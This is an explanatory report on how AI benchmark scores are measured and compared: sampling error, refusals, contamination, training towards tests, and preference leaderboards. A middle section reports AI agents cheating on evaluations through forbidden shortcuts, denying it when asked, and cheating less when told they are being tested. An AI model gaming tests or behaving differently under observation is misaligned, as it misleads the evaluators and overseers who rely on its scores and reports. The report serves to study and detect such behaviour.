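Both models' scores should also be based on the same number of attempts per task. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5%, but it would have scored 66.7% if only the best of its five runs on each task had counted. Comparing that best-of-five score with Astra's average of 63.7% would reverse the models' order.

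Two measures make the number of attempts explicit. If a model succeeds on c of m runs of a task, and a tester draws k of those runs at random, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first measure is the chance of at least one success, and the second is the chance that every attempt succeeds. A benchmark score averages each measure over tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a small coding model ten times on 500 software bugs. It solved 34.4% of the bugs on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure is relevant to someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, and the 15.5% figure to someone who will use whatever comes back.

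### The cost of picking the best setting

Part of a model's best score across effort levels is usually luck, so reporting only that score can mislead, even though customers can also choose the best effort level.

Suppose a developer tries four effort settings that are equally good, and that luck moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each result is right on average, but the highest of the four will be about 1.03 points too high on average, because the developer has picked the luckiest run. With two settings the bias is 0.56 points, and with six it is 1.27. If the standard deviation is 2 points, these figures double.

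The bias is small when one setting is much better than the others. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so chance probably doesn't explain why maximum effort scored highest. In the other harness, the top five settings were within 2 points of each other, and "high" scored above "max". The 99.9% that OpenAI published is the highest of those five results, which average 98.7%.

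Developers also report scores in different ways. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's standard method for Claude Fable 5 was to average five trials at maximum effort. An average at one fixed setting lacks the upward bias of a score picked as the best of several, so comparing the two slightly favors the model with the picked score. Testers can avoid the problem by choosing the setting in advance, or by running the winning setting again and reporting only the new result. If they search for the best setting, every model should get the same number of tries.

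### When a model refuses

A tester can count a refusal as a failure, let another model answer, or leave the question out. This choice can greatly change a model's score and rank. In Vals AI's test on GPQA Diamond, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th, so Opus 4.8 had supplied about 38 of the 93 points. On Vals AI's overall index, which has few questions in the affected fields, the same change lowered Fable's score by only 0.22 points.

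OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 92.6% on GPQA Diamond without a note on refusals. If the model refused as often as it did when Vals AI tested it, that figure must include another model's answers or come from a version with fewer safeguards.

The note for HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, is clearer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors' answers scored 43.7. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the automated grader. When Fable 5.1 refused, Opus 5 answered instead, so the 58.1% in the Fable 5.1 column is a joint score for two models. Opus 5 scored 56.4% alone. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the answers came from Opus 5, so readers can't calculate what Fable 5.1 scored on the questions it answered.

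Leaving questions out can make the remaining set easier or harder, so all the models have to be compared on the same reduced set. Agents' Last Exam did this for Fable 5. On the tasks that Fable completed without help, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On the whole set, with Opus 4.8 filling in, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also gives two rankings for its test of high-value professional work, one with all fields and one without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters had lowered some models' scores.

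The most useful report gives a score that counts refusals, a score that excludes them, and the share of questions refused. A biologist choosing a product needs the first, while a researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do needs the second.

### Developers and outside testers

Developers have advantages as testers. They can test a model before release, switch off its safeguards, and reserve hardware so that other users' traffic doesn't slow the test. They also know which settings suit the model, as the ARC-AGI-3 case showed. But the scores they report for rival models may come from several testers using different methods. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, those scores generally come from the other developers' publications or from public leaderboards.

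Readers also depend on the developer's description being right. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its earlier card for Fable 5, which had described a change to BenchCAD's grading that the published runs did not use. Omitted tasks can also distort a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models, because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 334 of those 477, its score would be 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

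An outside tester can run every model the same way and has less reason to favour one of them. But it has to accept the same safeguards and traffic as ordinary customers, and it may not know that a setting is lowering a model's score. It may also be unwilling to test a model if doing so puts secret questions at risk. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. If the developer and the outside tester describe their settings equally well, I would give more weight to the outside result when ranking models. The developer's result is often better evidence of the most a model can do.

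### The standard error of a score

Once the conditions match, the remaining question is how much of the gap could be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger collection that the author could have written. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move with a different sample. For questions marked right or wrong:

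SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A 95% interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

For Astra on GPQA Diamond, p is 0.960 and n is 198, so the standard error is 1.4 points. For Sol, with p at 0.946, it is 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

√(1.4² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.1 points

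The 1.4-point gap is about two thirds of its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +5.6, so chance could easily have produced it. This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty a little, because Sol's score is likely to be an average of several runs (94.6% of 198 questions is not a whole number).

The formula works less well on small tests and near 0% or 100%. A model that gets everything right has a standard error of zero, as if a perfect score on 20 questions proved that it would never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests and found that supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

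(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The ordinary formula gives an interval from 92.8% to 102.3% for Astra's 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4, but a score can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 87.4% to 99.6%.

Related questions cause a different error. If ten questions concern the same passage of text, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten separate questions. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

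SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions within a group, where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores and s̄ is the overall average. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Levels of the same ARC-AGI-3 game would need a similar correction. The correction is unreliable when there are few groups, as Bowyer and colleagues also found.

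### Comparing two models on the same questions

The calculation for Astra and Sol wasted some information. Both models answered the same questions, and both probably found the same ones hard. A paired test uses this by taking the difference d between the two models' scores on each question:

SE(paired) = √(Var(d) / n)

The standard error of the gap can also be calculated as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. A higher correlation makes this standard error smaller.

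OpenAI has not published question-by-question results, so the following counts are invented. They give Model A 190 correct answers (96.0%) and Model B 187 (94.4%):

| Invented counts | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 184 | 6 |
| **Model A wrong** | 3 | 5 |

The models differ on nine questions, which split 6 to 3. The gap is 1.5 points, with a paired standard error of 1.5 (2.2 if we ignore the pairing). The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to +4.5, so the lead could still be chance. An exact test is better with so few disagreements. If each of the nine were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur 51% of the time.

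The lead would not be significant with other invented counts either. Even if B never answered a question that A missed, the split would be 3 to 0, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. With one run per model, A must lead by at least six questions on GPQA Diamond, or 3 points, for the result to have any chance of meeting the usual 5% threshold. The same test casts doubt on a larger gap on FrontierMath Tier 4, where Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by four problems. Even the most favourable split, 4 to 0, has a 12.5% probability by chance. Astra's ten-problem lead over Claude Opus 5 passes the test easily.

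When question-level results are missing, the standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the gap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. For Astra and Sol this gives about 1.5 points, the same as in the invented example. The rule comes from tests with one answer per question, and averaging several answers can reduce the error considerably.

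### How many runs, and how many questions

The same model can score differently on the same questions from one run to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and it cut one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had already advised against changing the temperature to reduce noise, since the tester then measures a different configuration.

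Averaging more runs is safer. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement on this benchmark takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These numbers follow from a formula. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of δ at the 5% significance threshold needs about 2 × (2.8s/δ)² runs of each model, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s at 1.5 points, this gives 9 and 35 runs, since halving δ quadruples the number needed.

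Extra runs do nothing about the choice of questions, however. Miller writes the variance of a score as:

(variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

Only the second term shrinks as K, the number of runs, grows. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, going from one run to four halves the variance, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of the single-run variance. The tester should average each question's runs first, then calculate the standard error across questions. Treating five runs of 198 questions as 990 separate questions would make the result look far too precise.

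The same reasoning shows how many questions a benchmark needs. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions under one set of assumptions. The calculation contains a small arithmetic error. Those assumptions give the difference a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so the correct number is about 727. Both numbers are several times the length of GPQA Diamond.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

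If someone only wants to know which model does better on a fixed list of tasks, the only uncertainty is the variation between runs, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions. A claim about other tasks of the same sort must also account for the uncertainty from sampling the questions.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows that the answer can depend on whether chance means variation between runs or the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, each averaged over five runs. The margins for variation between runs were 1.9 and 1.5 points, which gives the 3.6-point gap a margin of about 2.4, so Opus 5.5 is probably better on these 100 tasks. The margins for the choice of tasks were larger, at 4.7 and 5.5 points. The two models' scores correlated at 0.42 across tasks, so the paired formula gives the gap a margin of about 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues resampled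 the tasks and got nearly the same result, with an interval from −1.4 to +9.7. This margin is wider than the gap itself, so Astra could well score higher on another 100 tasks.

Vrdoljak and colleagues found that the margins of error from the choice of tasks were two to ten times as wide as those from variation between runs. In most of Wang's comparisons, the runs added more noise than the questions did. These findings are compatible because Wang measured the noise of a single answer and looked at differences between models, where comparing them on the same questions cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Vrdoljak and colleagues looked at each model's own score, averaged over five runs. A tester with one run per task should therefore add runs first, while one who already has five should add tasks.

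The margins between runs are rough when they come from only five totals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the smallest, at 0.4 points, although its results on individual tasks varied the most. That much variation within tasks implies a margin of at least 1.5 points, so the 0.4 was probably luck. Wang recommends estimating this noise from the results on each question, which is far more precise.

### Many comparisons at once

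Readers can make dozens of comparisons from a release table, and some will look convincing by chance. If two models were equally good and a tester compared them on 40 independent benchmarks at the 5% threshold, about two comparisons would show a significant difference by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 87%.

The Holm correction is a common way to adjust for making several comparisons. The tester sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a gap at least that large by chance) from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and the tester stops at the first one that isn't. For example, hypothetical p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 are all below 0.05, but only the first is significant after the correction, because 0.03 is above the second threshold of 0.025 and the tester stops there. Vrdoljak and colleagues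 applied the correction when comparing Opus 5.5 with the six other models, and only the gap to Astra was not significant. *SciLENS* (2026) uses it across six benchmarks.

Corrections of this kind help a reader decide which individual rows to believe, but they can also distract from a consistent pattern. OpenAI's table has scores for both Astra and Sol in 38 of its 40 rows, and Astra does better in all 38. Many of those leads would fail a significance test individually, as the one on GPQA Diamond does. But if the two models were equally good, 38 wins out of 38 would be extremely unlikely, even allowing for some overlap between rows and OpenAI's having chosen them all.

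## Leaked questions, training towards a test and unearned passes

Luck can't explain GPT-6 Astra's consistent lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's table could still overstate how much better Astra is. A newer model may have been trained on more of the test material or more tasks like it, or may have found more ways to pass without doing the work, and a margin of error doesn't account for any of these.

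### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions, their answers or close copies. It usually happens by accident, because developers train on text and code from the public web, which includes many benchmarks. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites an analysis of 31 models that found signs of widespread contamination in mathematical reasoning.

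Training on even altered copies of test items can raise a score almost as much as training on clean material from the same field, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models.

A contaminated model may do much better on old questions than on equally hard new ones, or recite details of a question that were not in the prompt. Contamination tends to favor whichever model has more recent training data, because the questions have had longer to spread across the web. Each new generation can therefore look like a bigger improvement than it is.

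### Training towards a test

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without copying its questions. It might pay accountants to write spreadsheet exercises in the benchmark's format, or train the model in the same software the benchmark uses. Some benchmarks are suitable for both training and evaluation. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test of cybersecurity skills, says that developers can use exactly the same setup for both.

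The typical sign of training towards a test is a large gain on one benchmark and little change on other tests of the same skill. Such training favours the developer that practised for that benchmark, so two models may rank in the opposite order on a test that neither developer prepared for.

### Unearned passes

A pass is unearned when a model's output satisfies the marking rule but the model hasn't done the task. Sometimes the rule is too weak, as when a program's tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. In other cases the model takes a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up the answer. According to NIST, the US standards agency, this can happen on SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark uses real software bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent can find the solution in a newer version of the code.

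The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such shortcuts cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tests. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% of runs for five models. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

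The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do a software task that the model has an even chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

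*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. A ranking by raw passes could therefore put a model that cheats often above one that solves more tasks. Explicit rules and a warning of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more often.

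In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that, averaged over 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test.

Cheating rates may also depend on whether a model has reason to think it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. In the post, peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this one comes from a single artificial task. But if it holds more widely, a model that rarely cheats on an obvious test may cheat more often in ordinary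 work.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for passages that match the test, such as any run of 13 identical words. The developer can then remove the matches before training, or compare the model's scores on matched and unmatched questions afterwards.

*LastingBench* (2025) notes that paraphrases are hard for such searches to detect. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out that they can also miss translations. Benchmark designers can put a distinctive string of characters, known as a canary, in every file so that developers can find and exclude the files. But this doesn't help developers find copies that have lost the string.

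Outsiders usually can't search a closed model's training data for test questions, because developers don't disclose it. Some researchers look for statistical traces, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried several of these methods and found that none reliably identified which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can hide the traces of earlier contamination. Finding no such traces is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions.

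### Private, rewritten and recent questions

Another approach is to use questions that the model is unlikely to have seen. An organiser can split a pool of questions at random, publish one half and keep the other private. The halves should be about equally hard, so a much higher score on the public half suggests that the model has seen some of those questions before.

Keeping questions private doesn't stop developers from training models on similar tasks, and it prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys. Testing can also expose the questions, because a tester normally has to send them to the developer's servers to run a closed model. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 for this reason.

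If the questions are already public, a tester can change the names, numbers or wording and see whether the score drops. *LastingBench* describes one method that compares a model's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on similar replacements. It is hard to decide how much to change. After a light rewrite, a model may still benefit from having memorised the original solution, but a heavier rewrite may make the question harder even for a model that had never seen the original. Giving both versions to people who haven't seen either would show how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty.

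Testers can also use questions written after the model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised these questions, but it may have seen an older one with nearly the same solution. Testers also need the right cutoff date, since later stages of training may use newer material than the main text collection. The check soon stops working for newer models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that a benchmark that is uncontaminated now may be included in a later web crawl. It recommends recording the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training data.

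### Reading transcripts

None of these checks catches a model that looks up the answer during the test. Detecting this requires reading the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability evaluations. To study cheating on a larger scale, it also built an automated monitor and tested it against examples that people had already identified. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

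Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

Transcripts are much less useful for finding contamination. A model that reproduces a memorized answer may write the same thing as one that worked it out, especially if the transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning.

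### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 bug-fixing problems and kept 500. Developers routinely reported scores on it when they released models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to stop too.

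OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that a correct repair didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

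The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models were passing problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

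OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had memorised. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out details, while other models rated how much came from memory and whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

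This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised each model's score. OpenAI did not say how many problems each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores and rank the models fairly. The models may also have learned the repairs from the public code without seeing the benchmark, though that would help them just as much.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

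That top score is suspiciously high. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault they cited most often was weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. The other 24.7% mostly had faults that make a correct solution likely to fail, and a model that failed all of that 24.7% could not score above about 75%. Either the reviewers were too strict, or models passed some of these tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests checked for.

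### ExploitBench, old and new

OpenAI took a different approach with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because earlier exposure might have affected the scores, it built a second version from flaws in the previous three months, June to August 2026. OpenAI reported these results:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
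| Original ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | 21.5 points |
| June–August 2026 version | 39.0% | 5.5% | 33.5 points |

Astra lost 61 points and Sol lost 73. One possible reason is that the models had already seen material about the older flaws. The original benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Lee and Brumley acknowledge that the flaws and write-ups about them are public. In May they released the test environments and the transcripts of the public models' attempts. They argue that copying a published solution wouldn't earn credit, because the grader changes random values between rounds. In their own tests, none of the 429 submissions that relied on fixed values earned credit. But they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, and a model could still benefit from remembering the general method.

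The new questions may also be harder. OpenAI says that some of the 20 may be impossible under the test's rules. If only ten could be solved, Astra's 39.0% would be 78% of the achievable score. Sol's 5.5% is too low because of the 300-turn limit, and its 11.5% with fewer limits is a fairer figure.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The original benchmark records progress through 16 steps, while the new version counts only the last one. If OpenAI gave partial credit on the original, some of Sol's 78.5% could come from flaws on which it did not complete the last step. Partial credit matters less for Astra, since a perfect score would normally require completing the last step on every flaw.

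Both explanations fit the drop, and the published scores don't show which is right. OpenAI could first score both versions by the same rule, with the same limits, and find out which of the 20 new questions have a solution. Security specialists could then rate the difficulty of old and new flaws without knowing which set each came from. If they rated the two sets equally hard, exposure would become the more likely explanation.

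A comparison of models with different training dates would be better still. Suppose Model A's training data ends in January and Model B's in July. Flaws published in spring may be in B's training data but not A's, while those published in autumn are in neither. If B leads by 40 points on the spring flaws and by 15 on the autumn ones, the extra 25 points suggest that B was trained on material about the spring flaws, because a difference in difficulty between the two sets should affect both models. The estimate would be less reliable if either model scored near 0% or 100%, where there is little room for a gap to show.

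The models ranked in the same order on the new version. Astra leads by 27.5 points, even against Sol's 11.5%. With only 20 questions, a cautious standard error for that gap is about 13 points, so the lead is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The lead is also larger than the 21.5 points on the old version, although Astra could not have scored higher there. If exposure had produced most of Astra's advantage, the lead would probably have shrunk on new material.

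Astra also did better than Sol on other tests. On SRE-Bench, which OpenAI also chose because it was new, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from an outside evaluator's own challenges on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. These results are good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at this work, but we can infer little from the 100% about how often Astra would succeed on a flaw it had never encountered.

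### When training towards a test is real improvement

Developers can reasonably reply to complaints about training towards a test that practice on useful tasks makes a model more useful. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments" and the model is now better at following templates and laying out slides. A customer who needs slides benefits from that even if the training closely resembled a benchmark.

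The reply holds if the improvement carries over to new tasks that the developer didn't write or train on, and if the marking rule rewards what the customer needs. Suppose a developer trains a model to enter invoices in a simulated accounting program, and its benchmark score rises by 30 points. If its score on another company's invoices in different software rises by 25 points, most of the gain has carried over, but if it rises by only 5, the model has mostly learned the quirks of the simulation. For coding, a gain in passed tests is also worth less if the software's maintainers wouldn't accept the code.

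Training towards a test can produce a real but narrow gain. A model with a lot of invoice practice may really be better than a rival at entering invoices, but that is poor evidence that it would also be better at auditing accounts. The fact that practice can produce real gains doesn't excuse contamination or cheating, since a remembered answer or a forbidden shortcut won't help with a customer's new problem.

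Readers could judge the reply more easily if developers disclosed how their tests relate to training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses some of this for its safety tests. Half of the prompts in a fixed set designed to get round the model's safety training came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Developers could likewise keep some of each capability benchmark's task types out of training, and publish separate scores for the types the model had practised and those it had not.

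## Turning human preferences into scores

An answer key can grade exam questions, and a program can check whether code works, but neither method works for a market report or a slide deck. Two good reports on the same market can differ in structure, emphasis and length. Graders could mark each report out of ten, but one might give a 7 where another gives an 8. Choosing the better of two reports is easier, and a strict grader and a lenient one can still make the same choice. But we can't tell from a preference whether either report was good enough to use.

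### Public votes and expert graders

Arena, the best-known site for public votes, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A user types any request, gets answers from two randomly chosen models and votes on them. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Users have made over 10 million of these comparisons, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). The company now sells evaluations to model developers and other businesses, with sales running at $100 million a year.

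The other main procedure uses people who do the work for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for the OpenAI task set of the same name, which covers 44 occupations. Experts received the original request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so this method produces far fewer judgements than a public site. But an accountant who spends an hour on a spreadsheet is much more likely to notice a wrong total than a casual user is.

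### From judgements to a win rate

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, and it depends heavily on how the tester counts ties. Suppose graders prefer model A's work in 45 of 100 comparisons, prefer model B's in 35, and call the other 20 ties. A's win rate is 45% if ties count as losses, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 56% if the tester drops the ties. A wins or ties 65% of the time and B does so 55% of the time, so both developers could truthfully advertise a figure above half.

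A's 55% win rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so its lead could easily be luck. A win rate also depends on the opponent. Beating a weak model 70% of the time may be less impressive than beating a strong one 50% of the time, and a site with hundreds of models can't run every pairing equally often.

### From a win rate to a rating

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, solves this by giving each model one number, R. On the scale that chess players know as Elo, the chance that A beats B is:

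P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. Only the gaps between ratings matter:

| Rating gap | Stronger model's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The original Elo system uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − its expected win rate) and the loser drops by the same amount. With K at 32, the winner of a game between equals gains 16 points. Updating after every game suits chess players, whose ability changes over time. A model stays the same until its developer updates it, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter, and Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry.

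The formula assumes that a model's strength is the same against every opponent. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. That prediction can fail when, for example, C is good at the things A does badly. The starting point of the scale is also arbitrary. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1000, so a rating of 1100 there can't be compared with 1100 on Arena.

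A ranking can make tiny gaps look important. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text leaderboard in early September with a score of 1507 ± 5, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4. With a 2-point gap, the higher-scoring model is expected to win 50.3% of the time. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other, so users would prefer the first to the tenth at most 52% of the time.

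Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. The margin of error on a rating is therefore roughly 680/√n, where n is the number of votes, or about 22 points for 1,000 votes. For Fable 5's 27,189 votes it is about 4 points, slightly less than the published 5. One reason for wider margins, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is that the site reweights votes because some models appear more often than others.

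Arena now also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose entire score interval is above its own. Opus 4.6's interval ran from 1501 to 1509, and no model's interval was entirely above it, so its best possible rank was first.

### What moves a preference apart from quality

**Length and formatting.** On Scale AI's leaderboard, a model won only 20% of comparisons when its answer was 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Some of this preference may be justified, because a longer answer can contain more useful detail. Users also preferred answers with more headings, lists and bold type. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text, and Scale AI thinks they lost votes as a result. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps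 because they assumed the model was thinking harder.

In Arena's analysis of sentiment, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result.

Graders can sometimes identify a model even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who already prefers one model could use these clues to favour it. Users can also ask a model who made it, and Arena filters out votes from those conversations, which are less than 4% of the total.

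A model's preference ranking can depend on who votes and what they are asked. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. People called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, which an ordinary conversation may barely test.

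Public voters are unlikely to match a particular company's staff or customers. On Scale AI's leaderboard, 58% of users were under 35 and more than half had an advanced or professional degree, but 12.4% of their requests involved coding and 4.0% involved reasoning. Arena introduced a separate Expert leaderboard in November 2025, and its filter for difficult, specialised requests keeps 5.5% of all prompts.

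*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) fitted separate ratings for 115 active Arena users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo and only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. This is weak evidence that everybody needs a personal ranking, because the users averaged only 59 queries each, spread over 20 models, or about six appearances per model. Even someone with perfectly average tastes would get a very noisy ranking from so few votes. The gap between the two methods on the same votes also suggests that much of the disagreement with the overall ranking is noise.

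### Controlling for style

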